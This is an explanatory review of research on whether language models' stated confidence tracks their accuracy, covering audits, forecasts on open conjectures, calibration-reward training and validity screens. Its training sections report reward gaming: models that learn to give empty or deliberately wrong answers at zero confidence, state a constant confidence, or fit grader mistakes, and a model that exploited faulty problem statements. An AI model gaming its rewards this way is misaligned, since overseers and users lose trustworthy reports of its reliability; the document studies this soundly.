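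GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers in the clean folder a confidence of 90 or more, and 21 of them were wrong. In both the clean and full folders, it stated a confidence of about 98 and was right roughly four times in five.

Claude Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy. Sánchez describes the model as close to calibrated in the clean folder and mildly overconfident in the full one. That description is based on the answers it rated at 90 or more, where the gaps were −0.3 and +4.6 points. Over all its answers, the gaps were larger, at +2.3 and +7.7 points. Of the 20 clean-folder answers it rated from 80 to 89, only 65% were right.

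In the full folder, Qwen3.8-Max's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than Fable 5's did, although Sánchez also calls Fable 5's confidence the best separated of the six. None of the 10 answers Qwen rated below 60 was right, compared with 71 of the 76 it rated at 90 or more. Qwen was less accurate than Fable there, and its average confidence was 11 points too high, but its ratings would have been more useful for choosing which answers to recheck.

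Overconfidence increased with question difficulty. Sánchez labelled each question with the number of linked look-ups it was designed to require, from two to five. In the clean folder, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 100% on questions designed for two look-ups to 67% on those designed for five, and Gemini's fell from 100% to 57%. Both models still rated their confidence in every answer at 90 or more, so their overconfidence grew by almost as much as their accuracy fell.

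The size of these gaps depends partly on the grading. A program marked an answer correct only if it contained the expected text, so it wrongly rejected some answers that used a different date format or abbreviation. Accepting these variants changed 46 answers from wrong to right, about 3% of the total. Sánchez also judged two of the 41 questions defective. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more under the original grading, but only about half did after a provisional regrading. An average correction of 3 points would not close the 16-point gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sánchez doesn't give corrected scores for each model.

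### Missing facts and conflicting facts

Questions can also be hard because the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* varied these separately in 45 invented patient descriptions, each with three versions of the prompt. The model had to decide whether a patient's cognitive problems came from an Alzheimer-type disorder or from depression, and state its confidence. The descriptions varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis. Some left out a useful item such as test results, and others included signs of both conditions.

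The main model, GPT-4.1 nano, is small and fairly old. The table covers the 108 answers for which there was a correct diagnosis, 36 in each row.

| Information | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 100% |
| Conflicting | 78% | 86% |
| Missing | 73% | 94% |

Confidence was lowest when information was missing, although conflicting information caused more errors. After adjusting for the strength of the evidence, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points and conflicting information by only 0.1. The 78% in the table is lower than 84% because signs of both conditions partly cancel, which weakens the overall evidence.

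A doctor would want the model's confidence to reflect conflicting evidence. Five of the model's seven errors were in one group of nine answers, about patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's and some signs of depression. Its average confidence in that group was 73%, but its accuracy was 44%. Across all answers, the model was underconfident by about 15 points on average, so that average would have hidden its overconfidence in this group.

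Even in that group, confidence averaged 76% for right answers and 70% for wrong ones. The overall AUROC of about 0.87 also indicates that confidence tended to be higher for right answers, but it depends on only seven wrong answers, so a couple of different errors could have changed it considerably.

Four other OpenAI models took the same test. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919, GPT-4.1 mini 0.786 and GPT-5 nano 0.644. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC is undefined. Its average confidence was 79%, which made it 21 points underconfident. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, had the largest shortfall in confidence on this task because its accuracy was higher but its confidence was about the same as GPT-4.1 nano's.

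### Forecasts for unsolved problems

A model can also estimate its chance of success before it starts work, which would help mathematicians choose which open problems to give it. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They asked it to include only problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. On 12 August it gave each conjecture a probability of success from 0.50 to 0.99, then worked on them until 1 September.

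The researchers removed 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two it had solved while preparing the list. The other five had faulty statements, and the model had answered two of those by exploiting a missing condition. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, and a computer checked the proofs.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
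|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The average stated chance of success was 0.617, but the observed success rate was 0.103. The forecasts implied about 54 solutions. The Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for always stating 0.5 and 0.093 for always stating the observed success rate.

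Still, the model tended to give higher forecasts to the problems it solved (AUROC 0.714). It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher, but only 5 of the other 70. According to Khaitan and colleagues, high forecasts often came from spotting structure that did lead to a proof. The model's typical mistake was to treat a plausible reduction of the problem as a full solution.

### What choosing the problems does to the result

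The model chose its own problems, and this affects what the 51-point gap means. If the forecasts were calibrated, choosing only high ones would do no harm:

P(solved | stated chance ≥ 0.5) = average stated chance among the problems chosen

The forecasts were not calibrated, but the result doesn't show that the model overestimates its chances on open problems in general.

Suppose there are 1,000 open problems and the model has a 10% chance of solving each. It can't tell them apart, so its estimates contain random errors. It gives 0.60 to 100 problems and about 0.044 to the other 900. Its average estimate is 0.10, which is correct. But if it lists only the problems it rates above 0.50, the list has an average forecast of 0.60 and a success rate of 0.10, because selecting the highest estimates also selects those with the largest upward errors.

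Because models could not report confidence below 0.50, any model that solved 10% of the problems it listed would have been at least 40 percentage points overconfident.

The study's warning applies directly to a mathematician who asks a model which problems it could solve, because that request involves the same selection. It applies less well to someone who picks a problem first and then asks how likely the model is to solve it. The study also contains no problems that the model rated as hopeless. If the model could recognize those, it would rank the full set of open problems better than the study's AUROC of 0.714 indicates.

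Other features of the study make the ranking uncertain. The nine solutions came from about six arguments, since one argument solved two related problems and another solved three. Eight of the nine were on the half of the list reserved for lesser-known problems. Khaitan and colleagues don't report how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked harder on those it had rated highly, its forecasts were partly self-fulfilling.

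### Predicting success on longer tasks

Models also overestimate their performance when researchers choose the tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. Overconfidence seemed to be shrinking in newer Claude models but not in newer Llama or GPT models. The study did not let the models reason before estimating, because a reasoning model could have solved the task first.

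Models can still be overconfident after they finish a task. In Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, Gemini 3 Pro reviewed its completed solutions and predicted that 77% would work, but only 22% did.

On a task with many steps, an agent can predict that the task is beyond its ability or that its current attempt is going wrong, and the two predictions are easy to confuse. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separated them in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The ECE of the agent's confidence at each step fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 after training. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but distinguishing a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task remained harder.

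This distinction may explain why early forecasts work in some studies and not in others. The conjecture and programming studies compared different tasks, so forecasts could beat chance just by reflecting which tasks were hard. *Last Step Matters* (2026) followed agents through long research tasks and found that early measures of uncertainty did not predict failure. Those agents often switched lines of search, so uncertainty about an early step may have had little to do with the final answer. A company that wants to stop failing runs early needs to predict whether a particular run will fail, which is harder than predicting which tasks are difficult.

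### Does average confidence rank models or tasks?

Among the six models in Sánchez's audit, average confidence did not indicate which was most accurate. In the clean folder, the three most confident models were the three least accurate. In the full folder, confidence and accuracy had no clear relationship. The accuracies span only 6.5 points and each is uncertain by 7 or 8, so they are too close together to establish that more confident models were really less accurate. But the models differed as much in confidence as in accuracy, and someone who chose the most confident one would have had no reason to expect better answers.

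In *Confidence Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right on 55% of questions and overconfident on most kinds, so its average confidence was probably above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 76% and underconfident on every kind of question, so its average confidence was below 76%.

Average confidence worked better for comparing conditions within one model. All six models in the audit were less confident and less accurate in the full folder than in the clean one. But confidence fell far less than accuracy, by an average of 3.6 points compared with 9.3. A company that monitored only GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence would have seen a drop of less than one point.

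That success depended on the two conditions being nearly identical. They had the same questions, instructions and confidence request, and differed only in the number of irrelevant documents. Sánchez also gave five of the models a quiz on reading values from pictures of charts and tables, so we can compare two different tasks.

| Model | Confidence, charts | Accuracy, charts | Confidence, clean folder | Accuracy, clean folder |
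|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 82.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3 | 97.1 | 91.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9 | 96.1 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 84.3 | 99.9 | 85.2 |

All five models were more confident about the documents than the charts, but four of them were clearly less accurate on the documents. Only Gemini was more accurate on the documents, by less than a point. The table also shows that calibration can depend on the task. On the charts, GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated and Claude Fable 5 looks underconfident by 8 points, but Fable was better calibrated than Sol on the documents.

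Each model may have a typical level of confidence on a given task, which would help explain these results, but that level doesn't carry over from task to task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* supports this explanation for guessing an author's age, where average confidence ranged from 62 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was more confident than Fable 5 about documents (98 to 92) and less confident about authors' ages (62 to 68). An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's usual overconfidence on one task and subtract it from the model's confidence on another.

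## Can training make stated confidence follow performance?

A model's typical level of confidence comes partly from its training, so a developer could try to correct it by changing that training. Ordinary training does little to reward accurate statements of confidence, and some methods reward overstated confidence.

### Why ordinary training encourages overconfidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading encourages models to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a chance p of being correct earns p points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that knows just as much but admits when it is unsure. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different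 wrong dates in three attempts.

This argument explains why an unsure model answers at all, but not why it would state 95% confidence, since a reward for correct answers is the same whatever confidence the model states.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a more direct cause in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then train the chat model to earn high scores from the reward model. Leng and colleagues made two copies of the same response and added a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the response was poor.

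The team then trained Llama 3 8B with a reward model of this kind. When the training prompts never asked for confidence, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine. The bias was clear when some training prompts asked for confidence. When that model answered without step-by-step reasoning, its AUROC was about 0.5, and its accuracy and ECE added up to between 0.988 and 1.000 on all six question sets, as they would if it reported 100% confidence almost every time.

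One of the team's remedies scores the response without its confidence, which gives r, and compares r with a running average r̄. With s as the stated confidence from 0 to 1,

reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

High confidence now receives more reward on better-than-average responses and less on worse ones. On common-sense questions, this lowered ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 compared with ordinary training, but AUROC stayed at 0.58. The formula is also flawed because it is linear in the stated confidence, s, so the expected reward is always highest at a confidence of 0 or 1, even for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

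### A reward that is highest when confidence is accurate

A proper scoring rule is one that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The Brier score is an example. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine it with a reward for correct answers, and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

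reward = y − (q − y)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

If the answer has a chance p of being correct, then

expected reward = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being correct. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for an answer with a 0.4 chance, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

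This depends on the reward for a correct answer. If the reward were only half a point, the best expected total for an answer with probability p of being right would be p² − 0.5p. At p = 0.4, this is −0.04, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. One full point is the smallest reward for which a deliberately wrong answer never does better.

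Rewarding a model for abstaining teaches it less about confidence than RLCR does. Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, the model only has to learn whether its chance of being right is above 0.5. When they later asked it for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

### Results on familiar and new tasks

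Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training examples, so low confidence was often justified. They tested the model on HotpotQA questions with all the necessary paragraphs, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

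| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

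The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy, the same score it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. Comparing it with RLCR is slightly unfair, because its training never involved stating confidence. But asking it to analyze its uncertainty first lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so most of RLCR's advantage came from the reward.

RLCR's ECE of 0.03 makes its confidence look better than it was. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21 (lower is better), and a model with the same accuracy that gave its average accuracy as its confidence on every question would have scored about 0.235. RLCR's confidence scores therefore carried only a little information about which answers were right.

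RLCR roughly halved the untrained model's ECE on the new tasks, but the remaining average gap of 21 points is still large. On these tasks, the trained model's average confidence levels for its different answers to the same question also often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be right.

RLCR's advantage was less clear after training on mathematics. On mathematics problems, the separate classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR, and both had an ECE of 0.10. On other subjects, RLCR had the higher AUROC, 0.60 compared with 0.55. RLCR also worked on two other models, though Qwen3-8B still had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the Brier score, and draws on the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as with its answer.

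### Can a model satisfy the scorer without being informative?

A model rewarded only on its Brier score could earn the maximum reward by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence of 0. If its confidence is accurate, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, and it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0, the best possible values, but its accuracy was also 0.

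Some other proper scoring rules leave this loophole open even with a full point for correctness. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Adding it to the correctness reward gives accurate confidence an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward in that range. The researchers tested this with a guessing game whose prompt allowed an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave that answer almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, training with the logarithmic score caused no such collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%, so a flawed reward doesn't always lead to this behavior.

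A model can also lower its penalty by learning its average accuracy and stating it for every question. This is harder to notice because the answers stay good. In one experiment, the researchers started from the model trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to the text after its answer. On HotpotQA, the model's ECE fell to 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53 and its Brier score was 0.24, about the same as a constant forecast's.

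The scorer also depends on a grader, so p in the derivation above is the chance that the grader marks the answer correct. For HotpotQA, the grader was a program that required an exact match with the reference answer, so it marked a correct answer in different words as wrong. A model that maximized this reward would learn to predict how the program grades answers, including its mistakes. This follows from the formula, but Damani and colleagues did not test how much it affected their models.

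### Do models learn when they are right, or when they are consistent?

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before each model answered, a classifier attached to it predicted the probability the model would give to the correct option, so the prediction was not stated confidence. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

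The researchers compared the predictions with the models' accuracy and also with their consistency. For a question with M options,

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Consistency is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly across the options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not that option is right, but the probability it assigns to the correct answer is 0.97 if the option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

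Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the classifier's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73, although some of that gain may come from using a classifier instead of a written number. The table shows the correlations for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training and test subject | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
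|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly in arithmetic, but in medicine they were far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic topics were much more alike than the medical ones. Predictions followed consistency when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, and also when models trained on science or medicine were tested on arithmetic, so arithmetic itself does not explain the difference. Across individual questions, predictions also shifted from accuracy toward consistency as questions became less similar to the training data.

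The researchers suggest that a model can detect how consistently it would give the same answer to any question, but can learn how often it is right only on topics it has practised. This interpretation is based on small models answering without reasoning. If it holds more widely, a clinic's chatbot that always gave the same wrong dose for a drug would remain confident in that dose unless its training had included similar questions.

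### Transfer to new subjects and new requests

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained models to write better confidence scores. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how many agreed, and set the target score to the share of answers with that much agreement that were correct. For example, if eight of the ten answers matched but answers with that much agreement were correct only 35% of the time, the target would be 0.35. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on the first three subjects together.

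| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

AUROC also improved on new subjects, but by less. The calibration gains carried over less well, and calibration got worse on common misconceptions. The large drops in ECE in the first three rows should be read with some caution, because the researchers had removed many questions with ten matching answers from those subjects' training and test data. This lowered accuracy, and a model could greatly reduce its ECE by learning how hard the remaining questions were overall. Confidence suited to this harder set might be too low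 elsewhere, which could explain the result on misconceptions, but the researchers didn't test this.

Another experiment used the share of matching answers as the training target, without adjusting it for accuracy. AUROC hardly changed, but ECE was 0.27 higher on average. The ability to rank answers therefore came from consistency, and the accuracy adjustment mainly corrected the overall level of confidence. This fits what Yax and colleagues found on unfamiliar questions.

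The researchers also added a little random noise to the targets so that the model would not keep reporting the same few numbers. On trivia, it used 81 different confidence values with the noise and 12 without it. AUROC and ECE were about the same either way, so using more distinct values is not evidence of better confidence estimates.

In a second task, the model saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either this task or numeric confidence alone didn't improve performance on the other. Training on both together gave better numeric confidence on the new subjects than training on numbers alone, with an AUROC of 0.79 in medicine, for instance. But Llama 3.1 70B was worse at choosing between questions after training on both than after training on that task alone.

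### Training needs examples of low confidence

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a preregistered attempt that failed. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence target for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Under the plan, training used only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. Training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509.

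The filter had removed nearly all the low targets. A model could fit the remaining targets by writing 95% every time, so the training did not teach it when to be unsure.

The researcher then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions in an unplanned run, and AUROC rose to 0.774. AUROC was 0.501 in a control experiment that shuffled the targets among the questions, so the model had learned something from the targets beyond the format. But the model trained on the unshuffled targets stated either 5% or 95% confidence for almost every answer. Of the answers at 95%, 77.1% were correct, as were 22.3% of those at 5%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18.

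Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Wrong answers in the training data can't be the whole reason, because accuracy fell just as much with the filter. The paper also describes the targets as measuring self-consistency, but they count correct answers, which requires an answer key. A target based only on agreement between samples would be high for a wrong answer that the model repeated ten times.

The rescue is a promising result from one small model and one training run, chosen after the original plan failed. It needs a new test with the plan fixed in advance.

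### New wordings and option orders

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR with the same instructions they used in training, so their main results don't show whether its calibration would hold up under different instructions. Two of their side experiments suggest it would partly hold up. Telling the HotpotQA model to skip its analysis of uncertainty raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the new tasks, but both were still far better than the results of training for correctness alone.

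The other experiment used a version of the mathematics model that had first been trained on written examples of uncertainty analysis. On other subjects, it sometimes worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62 and raised ECE from 0.18 to 0.21. Because the warning also changed the answers, it may not have affected confidence directly.

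None of these studies appears to have tested reordered options. Steyvers and colleagues did check whether the order of the two questions affected the model's choice in their comparison task. GPT-4.1 mini chose the first question 55% of the time before training and 54% after, so there was little bias to remove.

A developer could include several wordings and option orders in the training itself, and the reward formula gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose a model states 0.95 under one wording and 0.75 under another for the same answer. At least one of these must differ from the true chance of being correct, but the average loss of reward can be as small as

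(0.95 − 0.75)² / 4 = 0.01

That is a weak incentive to remove a 20-point difference. The incentive is much stronger when a new option order changes the answer. If the model states 0.85 for each of two incompatible answers, their chances of being correct can't add up to more than 1, so the average loss is at least

(0.85 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.12

Training with this reward might therefore do more to fix confidence in contradictory answers than to remove small effects of wording. This prediction is based only on the formula. A wording that never appears in training has no effect on the reward.

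## How can the validity of a confidence score be tested?

Training may improve confidence only on familiar tasks and wordings, so a developer has to test a score in the setting where she plans to use it. The order of the steps matters, because a mistake in an early one can spoil every later result:

1. Name the decision that the score will support.
2. Fix the rule for grading answers.
3. Check that a program can read a score from the replies.
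4. Screen for scores that barely vary.
5. Measure discrimination and calibration.
6. Vary features that should not matter, such as the wording of the request.
7. Repeat the test on new tasks and after every change of model.

### Choosing a target and a grading rule

A clinic that screens a chatbot's individual replies needs to know whether each reply is correct. If it is deciding which kinds of question to give the chatbot, it needs the chatbot's success rate on each question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) measures that rate by sampling 100 answers per question. Even then, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points.

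The grading rule can determine which confidence method looks best. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on four models and four question sets, and the methods' ranking changed when only the grading rule changed. Random grading mistakes pull every method's AUROC toward 0.5, but mistakes that depend on answer length favour some methods over others. Long answers get low whole-answer probabilities, and some rules based on shared words also mark them down, so a method can get credit for predicting the grader's mistakes. Under such rules, answer length was a competitive confidence score. Length came last when language models graded the answers, and their grades agreed best with human grades.

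*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports a fault in the study's own scoring software. The study tested small open models on five versions of each prompt, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The software looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line, but models rarely put it there when they reasoned step by step. On a set of science questions with four options, the average accuracy of five models seemed to fall from 0.80 to 0.14, well below random guessing. When the researchers added "Final answer:" to the same reasoning and made each model pick a letter, accuracy was 0.81. Comparing confidence with the first set of grades would have made the models look extremely overconfident because of the scoring fault.

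### Replies without a readable number

The same study used a follow-up message to request a confidence score and measured the share of replies containing a number that a program could read. For Mistral-7B on film reviews, the share was 0.2% after one version of the task prompt and at least 94% after three others. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the lowest share from 0.2% to 32%. Averaging over all the prompts would have hidden the version that produced almost no scores.

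Dropping the unreadable replies can also bias the results. If a model wrote a sentence instead of a number when its confidence was low, the remaining answers would be more confident and probably more accurate than the full set. The study therefore reports the share of readable replies for every combination of model, question set and prompt, and leaves combinations below 80% out of its averages. A clinic can't leave out unreadable replies, so it needs a rule for them, such as sending them to a doctor.

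Some models gave readable confidence scores that were poorly calibrated. On MMLU-Pro, five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters had accuracies of 16% to 29%, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Changing how the models were asked for their confidence reduced one model's gap from 60 points to 32, but all five remained overconfident. On easier question sets, stated confidence was often at least as well calibrated as token confidence.

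Token confidence also needs a fixed definition. Replacing a letter's raw probability with its share of the total probability on valid letters changed the ECE by an average of 0.11. Most changes were small, but one was 0.89.

### Screening for scores that barely vary

Some personality tests include scales that detect people who answer "true" to everything, and psychologists check these scales before they interpret the rest of the test. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) proposes a similar check for confidence scores. The corrected version of November 2026 replaces the first version and two companion papers.

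The screen sorts a model's graded answers into four groups:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | a | b |
| Low confidence | c | d |

It then calculates three numbers:

L = b / (b + d), the share of wrong answers with high confidence

Fp = c / (a + c), the share of correct answers with low confidence

RBS = Fp − (1 − L)

RBS should be negative, which means that low confidence is more common on wrong answers than on right ones. For a score with only two values, AUROC = (1 − RBS)/2, so RBS gives no information beyond AUROC. L and Fp distinguish a model that is confident in everything from one that is confident in nothing, which AUROC can't do because it is 0.5 for both.

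A score is "Invalid" if L is at least 0.95, Fp is at least 0.50 or RBS is above 0, provided that the confidence interval shows the result is unlikely to be due to chance. It is "Valid" if none of these conditions holds and the whole interval for RBS is below 0. Nearly all other scores are "Indeterminate". To be "Valid", a score only has to track correctness measurably.

Cacioli applied the screen to 20 models. Each model answered 452 two-option questions, then chose to keep or withdraw each answer. The screen classified 15 models as Valid, four as Indeterminate and one as Invalid.

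| Model | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Invalid | Withdrew 95% of its correct answers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Indeterminate | Kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Indeterminate | Kept 26 of its 27 wrong answers |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Indeterminate | No detectable link between withdrawing and being wrong |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Indeterminate | No detectable link between withdrawing and being wrong |

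Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen model kept nearly all their wrong answers, but made too few errors for a firm verdict. If a model keeps all n of its wrong answers, the lower end of the 95% interval for L is

n / (n + 1.96²)

The screen requires the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers the model keeps to be above 0.90. This takes at least 35 errors if the model keeps all of its wrong answers, and 139 if it keeps 95% of them. A model that is 95% accurate would need 700 questions to make 35 errors and 2,780 to make 139.

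Few of the verdicts were stable. When Cacioli repeated the screen on 1,000 random halves of each model's questions, only 6 of the 20 models got their original verdict at least 90% of the time.

For confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the verdict also depends on the cut point above which confidence counts as high. Cacioli screened 33 models on as many as 1,500 exam questions each. With a cut point of 50, 24 models were Invalid, but with cut points from 90 to 95, 28 or 29 were Valid. The typical model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions, so a cut point of 50 counted nearly all of its answers as high-confidence. Cacioli recommends choosing one cut point in advance, preferably the threshold that the developer will use. A score that passes at that cut point isn't necessarily useful. For example, Gemma 3 12B was Valid at 95, but its AUROC was only 0.505, barely above chance.

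A model's result on one test also didn't predict its result on the other. Among the 20 models, the strength of the link between withdrawing and being wrong had a rank correlation of −0.07 with the AUROC of stated confidence on the exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, the only Invalid model, had an AUROC of 0.77 on those questions. The two tests used different questions and different forms of confidence score, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

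An error in the paper's first version shows why the data should be checked first. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 questions, and the software recorded each refusal as a confident wrong answer. As a result, that version mistakenly reported that R1 was more confident when it was wrong. Cacioli also settled several of the corrected rules using the same data that produced the verdicts, so the screen still needs a test on new models.

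### Tied scores

A model can pass the screen and still use too few confidence values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative. The model used eight confidence values and gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers raised accuracy to 97.9%. A user who wanted 98% accuracy would have to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7% of answers.

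Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. A common measure is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as a user rejects more of the least confident ones. Tied scores leave gaps between the points on this curve, so the area depends on how those gaps are filled. In one comparison of five methods, sampling agreement ranked first, with an area of 0.808, when straight lines joined the points. It ranked last, at 0.683, when accuracy was held constant until the next usable threshold.

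The researchers recommend the second method because of a problem at the end of the curve, where accuracy is set by convention to 100% once the user has rejected every answer. If most answers tie at the top score, the curve ends in a straight line from their actual accuracy to 100%, although no threshold could produce the values in between. AUROC avoids this problem as long as it gives half credit for ties.

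A developer with access to token probabilities can break many of the ties. In place of the number the model wrote, she uses an average weighted by the probability of each digit d from 0 to 9:

confidence in % = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

On the film reviews, this produced 630 different values and reached 98% accuracy by rejecting only 28.1% of the answers. Across four question sets, average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE stayed about the same, so the main benefit was a finer choice of thresholds.

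### How many answers does a test need?

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) cites rules of thumb for testing models that predict illness. They call for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it to estimate AUROC, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. For reported confidence, the scarce outcome is usually a wrong answer. If a model is 95% accurate, the test needs about 2,000 questions to include 100 errors and 4,000 to include 200.

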